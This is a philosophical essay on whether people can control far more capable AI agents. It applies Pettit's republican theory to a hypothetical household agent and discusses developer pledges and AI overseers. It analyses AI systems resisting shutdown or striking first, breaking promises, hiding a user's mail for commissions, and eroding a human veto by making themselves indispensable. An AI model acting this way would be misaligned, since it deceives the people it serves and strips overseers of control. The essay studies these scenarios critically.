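Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that giving AI systems legal rights would make people safer. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The law now treats AI systems as property. If a system shares only 40% of its owner's goals, and the owner could replace it with one that shares 80%, the owner will want to switch the first system off or reprogram it. The system can predict this and has reason to resist, which gives people a reason to strike first.

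This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, two prisoners each serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves four. Each does better by informing whatever the other does, so both inform and both serve three years. According to Salib and Goldstein, people and AI systems would each try to disable the other for the same reason, although both would be better off at peace.

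Threatening to switch the system off as punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Suppose the system counts being switched off as a loss of 1,000, but thinks there is a 90% chance of this happening however it behaves. Certain punishment would then add only 100 to its expected loss, and a 20% chance of detection would reduce that to 20. If the system could gain 100 by misbehaving, the deterrence condition would not be met.

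People could promise never to switch AI systems off, but they couldn't make that promise credible as the systems became more capable. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue for the breach. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. For example, people might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce each small bargain. Since both sides would gain each time, the prospect of further trade would eventually be worth more to each side than defeating the other.

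Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine people offering to let a young AI system grow into a superintelligence if it agrees to use a share of the universe's resources for a future that people would like. They think the superintelligence would break the agreement, partly because it would have no sense of honor. People often keep their word even when they would gain by cheating, probably because a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the habit of calculating the value of their reputation each time. Engineers train AI systems by a different process, and there is no particular reason it would produce the same feeling. Even humans often stop honoring agreements once they become much stronger than the other side, as when European settlers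 broke treaties with Native Americans.

A superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word once nobody could punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a system might be able to commit itself, but argue that people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or a mistake. They compare this to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing, you should pay $8,000 only if the chance that it works is above 80%. But a dealer who sees that you can't tell the difference will offer you the broken ones.

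Two programs that could read each other's code might escape the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FairBot, a program developed at their institute, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. But people can't read an AI system's mind this way, let alone the mind it will have when it is far more intelligent. A young system may also make a sincere pledge and still be unable to bind its successor, just as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

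Salib and Goldstein agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that a single grand bargain would be worthless, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems may keep their deals. They disagree about whether small bargains would keep restraining AI systems as the capability gap grew.

Salib and Goldstein give one reason to think they would. Even if AI systems became better than people at everything, they could still profit from hiring people for the less valuable work. A system that could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would lose $950 by spending that hour on paperwork worth $50. It should pay someone to do the paperwork even if she takes all day. This is a good argument that trading with people would be better for the system than ignoring them, but it doesn't show that trading would be better than taking what they have. The argument is also weaker if the system can cheaply run another copy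 of itself to do the paperwork.

The claim that AI systems will have no honor is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, and it could be wrong. Even then, the problem of verification would remain, because an honorable superintelligence and a dishonorable one would make the same promise, and people would have to decide whether to rely on it before they could tell which one they were dealing with. If trade did keep the peace, it would be because both sides had something to lose, so people would be safe only as long as that remained true.

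### What developers have pledged

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude limit what it does for their customers, but doesn't let them turn it against those customers' basic interests. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions, which addresses well-meant interference as well as exploitation.

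OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in a similar document, the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, it tells its assistant not to flatter users and never to steer them in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It counts psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as steering. A rule against pursuing the assistant's own agenda wouldn't by itself stop it from pursuing an insurer's, so users' protection depends heavily on what a business may instruct the assistant to do.

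Both companies have published standards that an agent hiding letters for commission would plainly violate. But they wrote these documents mainly to say how their models should behave, and few users will read them, let alone accept them as promises. In Owens's terms, they are closer to statements of intention, which require the companies to be sincere, have good grounds for what they say and warn people of changes. The standards are still useful because outsiders can compare a model's behavior with them, and a company that has written a rule against manipulation can't claim it never considered the problem.

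Each company can also rewrite its own document, and Anthropic says in its constitution that it expects to. In a passage on promises to oneself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hobbes argued that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release.

Anthropic made such a release in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety measures for increasingly capable models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

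That commitment was about dangerous capabilities, not the exploitation of customers, but it shows how a developer's pledge can end. Anthropic made the change openly, which is all that a statement of intention requires. If the commitment was a promise, only the people it was made to could release the company from it, and it would be hard to say who they were or how anyone could have asked them. A defender of the decision could argue that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Even so, a company gains more by dropping such a pledge as its rivals advance, and the people who rely on a pledge need it most when keeping it has become a disadvantage to the company. Only the risk to its reputation counted against Anthropic's decision.

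An agreement among rivals could reduce that pressure. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

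An outside auditor might raise the chance of detecting a breach from 0.05 to 0.2, but if the legal penalty is zero, the expected legal penalty stays at zero. Publishing the auditor's findings could still damage a company's reputation. The woman with the household agent isn't a party to the accord, so she can't demand that any company keep to it, and none would need her consent to leave.

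## What control by the people served would require

A developer's pledge gives the woman with the household agent grounds for complaint if the developer breaks it, but it doesn't give her control over the agent. Republicans think only control would free her from domination. She would have control if the agent could use its power over her only on terms that she set and could enforce.

Andrea has this kind of control over Bob while he holds the key to her drinks cupboard. Citizens differ from Andrea because they didn't set up the state's power, each is only one of many people subject to it, and they never all agreed on how to limit it. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, argues that citizens can still control that power. States exist because of history, not because some agent imposed them on us, and anyone who demanded more control than other citizens would be seeking power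 over them. People can also accept limits they never agreed to, if they all had equal access to the system that produced those limits.

The household agent falls between Bob and the state. The woman chose to use it, and what it does with her mail affects hardly anyone else, so in principle she could control that alone. But she shares the underlying model with many other customers, and no single customer can expect to decide how the developer trains it. She therefore needs full control over what the agent does with her mail and a fair share of control over the model.

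### Three conditions and a test

In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2012) argues that people control a state only if their influence on it is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. Influence is individualized if each citizen has an equal share of it, so that members of a permanent minority aren't left with none. It is unconditioned if it doesn't depend on the government's goodwill, and efficacious if it determines what the government does. The table shows what secures each condition in Pettit's ideal state and what that condition might mean for the household agent.

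| Condition | In a state | For the household agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equally shared | Any citizen can contest a decision, even a popular one. | Any customer can challenge what the agent did with her mail, however little she pays. |
| Unconditioned | Citizens are ready to resist abuses. | Her controls keep working even if the agent or its developer would rather they didn't. |
| Effective | Institutions keep lobbies and electoral pressures from distorting popular influence. | The agent does what she instructs, and an insurer's commission can't change that. |

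A settings page might meet the first and third conditions but fail the second. If the developer can remove the page in its next update, the woman controls her agent only as long as the developer lets her.

No system of control can settle every detail of what a government does, so Pettit proposes the tough-luck test to tell when people have enough control. Suppose the government builds a prison near your house. You and your fellow citizens have enough control if you have good reason to think the decision went against you through tough luck, and not because of a hostile or indifferent will. In his 2026 draft, Pettit adds that a decision can pass the test even if an official bore you a grudge, provided the system, working properly, would have put the prison there anyway.

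Suppose the household agent throws away a cruise brochure. If the woman told it to discard travel advertising, and could look through the discarded mail and take things back, then missing the cruise was tough luck. But if the developer could have had the agent hide the brochure to please another cruise line, and nothing would have stopped the developer, she has reason to suspect more than tough luck.

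A capability gap between the agent and the person it serves makes the test harder to pass. The agent can give a plausible reason for discarding almost anything, so its word isn't enough to show that she was merely unlucky. She needs evidence from a source the agent doesn't control.

### Sharing control over one model

Pettit also requires that popular influence push the government in a direction that everyone willing to live on equal terms with others is ready to accept. In *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, Ingham (2015) objects that the democracy Pettit describes would only stop the government from violating principles that everybody accepts. Every citizen could still reject a policy that respects those shared principles, each because of some principle of her own.

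Ingham shows that such a system can respond strangely to people's views. His example involves theories of justice, but we can adapt it to a developer that must choose one default for all its customers. The agent could show them every offer, only the cheaper offers, or only offers from insurers that pay the developer. The developer likes the third option best and the second least, but it must respect any principle that all its customers accept.

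Suppose there are two customers. Both accept the principle that paying insurers should get no special treatment, which rules out the third option. The second customer also believes that the agent shouldn't waste people's time, so she would accept only the cheaper offers. The first customer doesn't share that belief, so the developer is free to show every offer, and does. The second customer then gives up both of her principles and now believes simply that people should see everything. Because of this change, the two customers no longer share a principle that rules out the third option, so the developer drops the default she has come to approve of and switches to that option.

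The developer's other customers might prevent this by demanding a ban on any option that everybody rejects, since both customers still reject the third option. But Ingham also proves, more generally, that popular control as Pettit models it either sometimes responds perversely or lets a single citizen's views fix policy. This is a good reason to leave as many decisions as possible to individual customers, because nobody has to combine their views if each can choose her own default.

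### Contesting a decision

Suppose that the woman can take a complaint about her mail to an independent tribunal, which decides who is right and can order the developer to put things right. This protects her even if she rarely complains. *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (Pettit 2025) counts citizens who are merely poised to protest as exercising a standby form of control. It also allows independent organizations and inspectors to protest on their behalf.

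A capability gap weakens this check because she may not notice that anything is wrong, and the tribunal may not understand the agent well enough to judge her complaint. A tribunal may also lack the information it needs even when the system is simple. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as the judges received warnings about its limitations. Rost points out that COMPAS was a simple statistical model and that later research found it no better than untrained volunteers. People couldn't examine its reasoning because its developer claimed it as a trade secret, and the court could not compel disclosure. A court that can't examine a simple program is unlikely to do better with a sophisticated agent whose developer also claims trade secrecy.

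An inspector can sometimes get around both difficulties by checking at random. Suppose the post office photographs all 300 letters the woman gets in a year, and the agent can't alter the photographs. An inspector picks 30 at random and asks her whether she received those letters. If the agent hides six letters a year, the chance that the inspector picks at least one of them is about 47% in one year and about 85% over three years. The inspector doesn't have to outwit the agent, because the agent can't know which photographs the inspector will pick. The inspector and the woman also don't need to understand insurance as well as the agent does to see that a letter is missing.

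The woman is also the best judge of whether she would have wanted a particular letter. This makes her mail easier to control than many public decisions, where people disagree about what counts as success. But she can bring a challenge only after the event, when a cheap offer may already have lapsed, so the tribunal would need the power to award her compensation.

### Leaving for a rival

If the woman distrusts her agent, she may be able to switch to one from another company. She controls this choice entirely, because she doesn't have to prove anything or get anyone's agreement. But switching is a blunt way to object to how one letter was handled, and it doesn't reverse that decision.

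Being able to leave also protects a user only against losses greater than the cost of leaving. Suppose she would need two days to teach a new agent about her doctors, bills and habits, and she values that time at $200. Her present developer can then cost her almost $200 more than a rival would before she gains by leaving, even if she knows about every dollar. The better an agent knows her, the more she loses by starting again. A law that let her take her records with her would reduce that loss.

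A capability gap between an agent and the person it serves makes it harder for her to know when to leave. She may not notice what she is losing by using the agent, and the obvious way to compare it with its rivals is to ask the agent itself, which could mislead her.

Pettit adds that leaving a state frees someone from domination only if there is a non-dominating state to go to. Similarly, if every agent on the market can hide letters without anyone finding out, the woman can choose which of them has power over her but can't choose to be free of that power. Competition would probably still get her better treatment, though in Pettit's terms that would give her more latitude but not more liberty.

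### Stopping or correcting the agent

The woman might be able to switch off the agent in her home, but only the developer can correct the underlying model. Her off switch lets her veto what the agent does but not decide what it does instead. The switch is also of little use if she can't manage without the agent. To use the switch freely, she would need her bank to keep paying her regular bills and her clinic to answer the telephone.

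Rost considers whether a system far more capable than its overseers could remain corrigible, meaning they could still correct it or shut it down. The system might value being correctable. Its designers might have built constraints that it can't get around however clever it is, though nobody has shown how to do this. It might be unable to get around them, but then it wouldn't be as capable as he supposes. Or it might work out for itself that accepting correction is wise because it needs people's trust.

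In republican political theory, a system that accepts correction only because it values doing so, or thinks it wise, is still a kindly master. The people it serves control it only if something would stop it when it tried to resist correction. That safeguard becomes harder to build as the gap between the system's capabilities and theirs widens.

Rost compares a superintelligence to the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, and because he lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. A superintelligence might have no such reason to step down.

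A time limit could help with a less capable agent. Suppose the post office stops giving the agent access to the woman's mail at the end of each month unless she renews its permission at the counter. She can then end its power by doing nothing, without first catching it doing wrong. She may well renew out of habit or because the agent reminds her, but the agent can't renew its own permission. Whether people would wrong a more capable system by keeping this kind of hold over it is a separate question.

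### What the law gives her

Customers can't inspect a model's training or run thousands of tests on it, so they need public officials to do it for them. Under European law, much of the resulting control belongs to officials. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has let the European Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. A product like the household agent would run on such a model. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and require it to make changes or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

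All of these powers belong to the Commission. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has a right to complain about the model's developer. The woman can complain to a national authority if she thinks someone has broken the Act, but the authority only has to take her complaint into account. The Act gives her no way to make the Commission fine a developer, although a developer can challenge a fine in court. The rules for these models mostly cover documentation, copyright and large-scale risks, so hiding an insurance offer might not break any of them, and ordinary consumer law would probably be more useful to her.

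Republicans don't object to officials as such. Pettit thinks officials who regulate a narrow field should usually be appointed, because elections would tempt them to please particular supporters. Citizens can still control appointees if the procedures are open, the appointees have clear instructions and other bodies can review what they do.

Scholars disagree about how far citizens control the Commission. Rost notes that courts, the European Parliament and the member states all check it, but he cites the political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix, who argue that it faces too little political contestation. The woman's influence over her agent therefore has to pass through elected politicians, then the Commission, then the developer, and it may weaken at each stage. She is still better off than if the developer answered to nobody, but if this were her only protection, it would be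 hard to say that she controlled the agent.

Regulators face a capability gap too. The Commission can demand a document, but its staff must understand it well enough to notice what the developer left out. If they have to rely on the developer to explain its model, they are in much the same position as the woman who asks her agent about its rivals.

### Whether people can control what they can't match

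In his 2026 preprint, Rost argues that this difficulty affects all our ideas about government. He imagines a superintelligence with authority over one limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override it and must regularly renew its authority. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

He assesses this arrangement on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, non-domination, subsidiarity (whether it decides only what lower levels of government can't) and institutional resilience. In four of them he finds structural failures, which would persist however engineers built the system:

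- Legitimacy fails because citizens couldn't follow the system's reasoning well enough to judge whether it justified the decisions.
- Non-domination fails because they couldn't effectively contest those decisions.
- Subsidiarity fails because the system would do almost everything better than people, who would keep giving it more to do.
- Resilience fails because everyone would depend on a single system.

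Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two call for new political theory. He expects the problems with accountability and corrigibility to depend more on technical progress. The subsidiarity problem could easily arise on a small scale in the woman's home. She might let the agent pay her bills, then choose her insurance, then decide which symptoms to mention to her doctor. Each step could be sensible and freely chosen, and she could still end up with little control over her own affairs.

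Rost explains the failures by arguing that theories of government have always assumed cognitive comparability, his term for a rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Legislators can read a central bank's minutes, question its governors and appoint new ones. If the minutes are obscure, the questioning may make up for it. But when overseers can't understand an institution at all, every check weakens at once. Three checks that each miss one abuse in five would together miss only one in 125 if they failed independently, but would miss one in five if they all depended on the same understanding and failed together.

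One objection is that people often control experts they could never match. Few patients can tell whether a surgeon has chosen the right technique, but a patient can refuse an operation or get a second opinion, and she will notice if her knee still hurts afterwards. If she sues, a judge with no medical training can hear from experts on both sides. Likewise, legislators don't need to know how to run a central bank to see that prices have doubled.

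These examples show that the people served don't have to match the expert themselves. But in each example some other human could. A second surgeon can assess the first one's work, and legislators have economists of their own. Rost's argument is about a system that no human expert could assess, so the examples don't refute it.

Some of the patient's checks don't depend on experts. She could refuse an operation that no human surgeon understood, and she would know whether it had cured the pain. Refusing protects her as long as nobody misrepresents her options, and judging by results works when the results come soon and she can recognize them. With these checks, the woman might be able to control a superintelligent agent that only sorted her mail. She would have much more trouble with one that managed her pension, because a bad decision might not show for thirty years and she couldn't easily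 tell it from bad luck. So Rost's claim is too strong for every kind of power, but it is plausible for power whose effects are slow or hard to recognize.

His definition of "radical" also makes the claim seem more informative than it is. He calls a capability gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough to sustain the usual checks, so it is true by definition that those checks fail when the gap is radical. People still need to know which real gaps are radical, and this probably varies from task to task.

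### AI systems as overseers

Another AI system might be able to assess an agent when no human expert can. The woman could have a second agent that gets the post office's photographs, compares them with the letters she has seen and tells her if any letters are missing. Rost suggests that systems with different goals could check one another, and that this might reduce domination and dependence on a single system.

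The second agent, which oversees the first, might become another master. When critics raised the same worry about citizens who together check the state, Pettit replied that citizens have no shared plan for attacking an individual. A highly capable overseer, though, could make new plans of its own, so its access would have to be limited. If it can only look at photographs and send the woman messages, it can't hide a letter or spend her money. It could still raise a false alarm or tell her that all is well when it isn't. She could test an alarm by asking for the letter, and occasional random inspections would help detect false reassurance. An overseer that could overrule the first agent would be more useful, but she would then need a check on the overseer.

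It also matters who supplies the overseer. If one developer supplies both the overseer and the agent it oversees, that developer can instruct both, and copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. An overseer from a rival company would be more independent, unless that company also takes commissions from insurers. The user would be best protected if she chose the overseer herself and could replace it without the first developer's agreement.

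Even an honest and independent AI overseer may be of limited help when it disagrees with the agent it oversees. If the overseer says that a letter is missing, she can ask for the letter. But if it says that the policy the agent recommends will serve her badly in twenty years, she has two conflicting expert opinions and may have no way to choose between them. She could decide in advance to keep her existing policy whenever the two disagree, which would leave her in control, though she would sometimes miss a better policy. The overseer gives her control when it shows her something she can judge for herself, but if it can only give her its own verdict, she has to trust it instead of the agent.

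## What it takes for a capable system to stand as an equal

The woman will never be as good as her agent at comparing insurance policies, and giving her an overseer won't change that. But many people live together as equals despite enormous differences in ability, so the gap doesn't by itself rule out equality between her and the agent. It helps to separate three things "equal" can mean.

Two parties are equal in ability if each knows and can do about as much as the other. They are equal in power if each can do as much to the other as the other can do in return. They are equal in status if neither ranks below the other, so each can refuse the other's requests, make claims on the other and expect an answer.

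### Doctors and patients

In ancient Rome, many doctors were slaves. Such a doctor knew far more medicine than his owner, who might follow his advice. But the owner could still sell him or have him whipped, so the doctor's greater ability did not make him the owner's equal.

A patient knows much less medicine than her doctor, but the two are equal in status. She can refuse a treatment, see another doctor or complain to a medical board. They each have one vote, and the doctor has to wait behind her at the bakery if she gets there first.

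Suppose her country passes a law that lets any doctor confine a patient to a hospital by signing a form, with no appeal. The law doesn't add to her doctor's medical knowledge, and he may never sign the form. But she now has a reason to laugh at his jokes and to think twice before asking for a second opinion. Repealing the law would restore her standing, even though he would still know more medicine than she does.

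A difference in ability therefore threatens equal status only when it gives one party power over the other. It usually gives some. A doctor, for example, can mislead a patient about her options more easily than she can mislead him, which is partly why rules about informed consent exist. The household agent's abilities give it more of this power than a doctor has, since it also decides which letters the woman reads.

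### Looking the agent in the eye

People pass Pettit's eyeball test if none of them has good reason to fear or defer to another because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, whatever they feel. A timid man who fears a shop assistant with no power over him is still free, and a slave is unfree even if she is too brave to fear her master. The reason must also come from a power to interfere. Someone who defers to a rich aunt in the hope of her affection or patronage may have good reason to do so, but that doesn't make him unfree. The test doesn't require perfect protection, so people can pass even if others could impose trivial penalties on them.

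Suppose the woman has noticed that her agent gives fuller answers when she asks politely. If this happens only because polite questions came with fuller answers in its training data, her reason for good manners is a practical one, like the reason for holding a saw at the right angle. If the agent could start leaving letters out of what it shows her after a rude remark, and nobody would notice, she has the kind of reason for deference that Pettit has in mind. The agent's own manners don't change this, because an agent that constantly apologizes may make her feel like its superior while it still controls what she sees.

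Robert Sparrow used the test as further evidence that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. In a passage that Luck quotes, he argues that people can't have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence "because we will not be its equals". He adds that its power would in effect make them its pets. If "equals" here means equals in intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow, as the example of the doctor shows. The superintelligence's power is what matters. One that could only check mathematical proofs would be more intelligent than anyone alive, but hardly anybody would need to flatter it.

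Luck replies that people's relationship with God would fail the test too, because God's power and intelligence are greater still. But this isn't obvious, since nobody can flatter a perfectly good God into kinder treatment or provoke such a God into cruelty. The same is true of an agent that would handle the woman's mail the same way whatever she said to it. People might have no good reason to fear or defer to such a God or agent, even though its power would be unchecked.

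So either the eyeball test is only a rough guide to domination, or an incorruptible master does not dominate. The first answer fits better with the rest of Pettit's theory, which doesn't count a master's good character as protection. In practice the two standards will rarely give different results, because the woman can't tell whether her agent is incorruptible.

### Being ranked below someone

Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler defend relational equality, the view that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, not how much each has. A society could divide its money evenly and still expect some people to step off the sidewalk when others pass. Pettit connects this view to his own theory, which requires that citizens be equally secure against domination. But people can treat someone as an inferior without having any power to interfere with her, for instance by ignoring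 everything she says at meetings.

Niko Kolodny's theory of subordination covers both kinds of case. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, which is the main subject of Pettit's draft, he holds that every person has a claim against being set beneath another in a social hierarchy. Three kinds of inequality can put her there:

- Someone else has power over her.
- Someone else has more power than she has over how third parties behave.
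- Someone else gets more respect, courtesy or help than she does, for no good reason.

As Pettit reads him, an inequality of power becomes subordination only when it shows in what people do or feel. The stronger party may use the power or welcome it, perhaps by accepting gifts from someone trying to placate him. Or the weaker party may submit, by worrying about what the stronger party might do or feeling grateful that he hasn't done it.

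Even then the inequality may be fairly harmless. Kolodny describes "tempering factors" that make a relationship less like slavery or caste. An inequality is tempered if it is brief, covers only part of life, restricts people only slightly or is easy to escape. It is also tempered if egalitarian rules govern it or the parties are equals in some deeper relationship. A doctor's authority over a patient has most of these features. An appointment lasts fifteen minutes and concerns the patient's health, the patient can go elsewhere, and the two are fellow citizens. The inequality with the household agent is less tempered, because the agent works all day, handles its user's money, mail and health, and would take days to replace.

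Requiring subordination to show in people's conduct or feelings has an awkward consequence. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if subordination is the problem, Torvald can solve it by being entirely goodwilled and perhaps regretting his power. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit. It would then seem to follow that she ought to try and is partly to blame if she doesn't, which is harsh given that her husband controls her money.

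It also makes non-subordination an easy standard for an artificial agent to meet. The agent would need to leave its power unused and take no pride in it, and the woman would need to feel neither fear nor gratitude. Kolodny could reply that people rarely keep such feelings out of a relationship in which one side could ruin the other. That is probably true between people, but many of us are indifferent to our software, and on this account indifference would do a lot to prevent subordination without changing the software's power.

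### A master who ranks above nobody

Kolodny restricts subordination to natural persons, meaning individual human beings, partly because he thinks ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. A town council has far more power than I do, but it makes little sense to call it my superior in the way a duke might be. He accepts that the will of such a body can still have power over people, and extends this to any "collective or artificial person". He presumably means bodies like companies, but if the point also holds for machines, the household agent could dominate the woman without ranking above her.

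A machine is not much like a council, though. A council is many people, and nobody can have a conversation with it. The household agent talks to the woman every day, corrects her mistakes and may come to sound like someone whose opinion matters more than hers. Ranking the two of them is not obviously a mistake. Although Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, in which machines have no place, a hierarchy can evidently include members who aren't human, since people have long ranked themselves below gods and angels.

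If Kolodny is right to exclude machines, the complaint may instead be about the people who control them. He argues this way about the state, which he says is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". A citizen can't rank below the state, but she can rank below the officials who decide what it does. Similarly, the woman could complain that she ranks below the managers who decide how her agent behaves.

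Kolodny thinks officials can hold great power without becoming anyone's superiors. Their power must have an impersonal justification, and they must use it only for impersonal reasons. Their decisions must also apply to themselves. Citizens must have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and officials must answer to citizens in a way that citizens don't answer to them. A developer that takes commissions from insurers would fail several of these conditions, because its managers would be using their power for profit, might keep a version of the system without commissions for their own families, and would answer mainly to shareholders.

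A better developer might meet every condition except equal influence, since customers don't elect managers. Kolodny leaves open whether that condition is strictly necessary. Pettit raises a more basic doubt about whether it is enough for officials to choose to meet these conditions, or whether someone has to force them to. Managers who could stop whenever they liked would still be masters, even if they were kind.

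The comparison with officials is also imperfect, because an official decides to imprison someone, whereas no manager decides to hide a letter when the agent does so on its own judgment. The managers can still answer for having sold an agent that could do it. But if the company has gone bankrupt while the agent keeps running in the woman's cupboard, there may be no human being ranked above her. Under Kolodny's theory, she would then have no complaint about subordination, even though the agent still decides which letters she reads. That is a good reason to treat domination as a separate wrong from subordination.

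Artificial agents could also change how people rank against one another. Suppose that customers who pay for the most expensive agent always get a clinic's earliest appointments. Even if every customer had perfect control over her own agent and no agent dominated anybody, some people would have more influence than others over what the clinic did. Kolodny's theory identifies that problem more directly than Pettit's.

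### Two gunslingers

If, as the philosopher Andreas Schmidt has argued, domination can be mutual, then equal power over each other isn't enough to make people and artificial agents equals. For example, two equally fast and accurate gunslingers in a town without a sheriff have equal power, but either could shoot the other at any time.

If two armed men face each other and whoever draws first always kills the other before he can fire back, each lives only as long as the other permits. Being evenly matched doesn't help either of them. If the victim can usually fire back, their situation is somewhat better, because each risks his own life by attacking. In Ingham and Lovett's terms, the second gun raises the cost of interfering.

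But the same guns give each man a reason to strike early. Suppose each would gain 10 by killing the other and counts his own death as a loss of 100. If *p* is the chance that his victim fires back and kills him, shooting is worth

10 − 100*p*

to him on average. If *q* is the chance that the other man will otherwise shoot him first, waiting is worth −100*q*. So shooting is the better choice when *q* is greater than *p* − 0.1. When *p* is 0.5, a gunslinger who thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other will shoot has reason to shoot first. Since the other man can do the same calculation, each also has to worry about how frightened the other is.

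According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, domination typically involves an imbalance of power, and a critic of Schmidt could make this a requirement. The gunslingers would still be in danger from each other, but neither would have a master. This seems arbitrary, because if one man's eyesight got slightly worse, he would acquire a master, although the other could have killed him all along.

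Another possible reply is that neither man's power is unchecked, because the other is armed too. This is partly right when the victim can fire back, because the threat deters some attacks. But the threat gives a man no control over an opponent who is angry or frightened enough to accept the risk. Pettit's definition doesn't require the dominating party to be stronger overall, and each gunslinger has good reason to fear the other's power. So Schmidt's conclusion seems correct, at least when whoever shoots first is likely to survive.

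A sheriff could keep two armed men equal by taking away both their guns or by giving them both bigger ones, but taking the guns away would also make the men much safer. Equal status therefore depends on limiting what each party can do to the other, which matching their powers doesn't do.

Giving the woman and her agent equal power to harm each other would be a similar mistake. Suppose she can erase it with one command, and it can empty her savings account with one payment. If the agent doesn't care about being erased, her threat won't deter it. If it does care, it has a reason to use the account against her before she gives the command, and she has a reason to erase it at the first sign of trouble. She would be better off with a bank that refuses large payments without her signature.

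### People as the masters

So far the danger has been that the agent would rank above the woman or have power over her. But people who can alter or stop an agent whenever they like have unchecked power over it, and republicans would normally call them its masters. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) is about the human veto, people's standing power to change or end what an AI system is doing. Clark notes that the veto is itself an arbitrary discretion over the system, but sets that point aside and asks what a system that regards its goal as settled loses because of the veto.

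People might revoke the system's goal at any time. A system that aims at human welfare can't reduce this risk by killing people, because that would defeat its goal, but it could make them less likely to use the veto by influencing them or making itself indispensable. In the extreme case, people would formally keep the veto but never be able to use it in practice. A slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side does something similar, though a highly capable system might be much better at it. If Clark is right, people who rely on being masters may gradually lose control to a servant who means them well.

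Clark acknowledges that the argument has limits. A system that was unsure of its goal, or thought that people might correct its mistakes, would have a reason to keep the veto working. Researchers disagree about how many systems will regard their goals as settled.

Many people would reply that a machine can't have a complaint about its master, however capable it is. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as people and many animals do. If the household agent has no moral status, switching it off wrongs it no more than switching off a lamp wrongs the lamp. The agent may still fit the definition of a dominated party, since others can frustrate its goals at will, but the domination would not be bad for anyone.

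This reply succeeds for any system without moral status, but it may not cover every future system. Many people doubt that current AI systems matter morally, yet some prominent theories hold that consciousness arises from certain ways of processing information, which future systems might use. Pettit assumes that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons. Taken literally, this would exclude a conscious machine. But he makes the assumption while discussing groups, and his reason is that dominating a group matters only through its effect on the group's members. A conscious machine would have no members, so excluding it would need a different justification.

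### Servants who want to serve

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) argues that engineers who tried to avoid the problem by building agents that want only to serve would wrong any of those agents that had moral status. Bales deliberately considers a hard case, in which the servants are about as intelligent as people, they enjoy their work, and nobody asks them to do anything immoral. They are also free to leave at any time, and their makers never had to overwrite any earlier desires.

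Bales argues that the makers of these servants have damaged their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. The complaint can't be that someone owns the servants or forces them to work, because they can leave. One reason Bales gives is that all of such a servant's aims come from somebody else's. It vacuums because a person wants a clean floor and cooks because a person wants dinner. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself to serving her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants. She seems to lack self-respect, although even she presumably has a few wishes of her own.

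The other reason concerns where the desires came from. In an example by Alfred Mele, Ann is a hardworking graduate student and Beth is a more relaxed one. A dean hypnotizes Beth to make her like Ann, which leaves the two with much the same psychology, but only Ann seems autonomous. Everyone's desires have outside causes, including parents and biology, so Bales needs to explain why some causes damage autonomy and others don't. On Mele's account, implanted desires damage autonomy when the person can't shed them. Bales prefers to attribute the damage to disrespect, which a maker shows by creating an agent as a tool for satisfying the maker's own wishes.

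Dog breeding seems to be a counterexample, because breeders bred Labradors to enjoy retrieving and few people think this was wrong. Bales answers that Labradors have many desires that don't depend on their owners' wishes, and often want to fetch long after the owner has had enough. They are also much less sophisticated than the servants he has in mind, so respecting them may require less.

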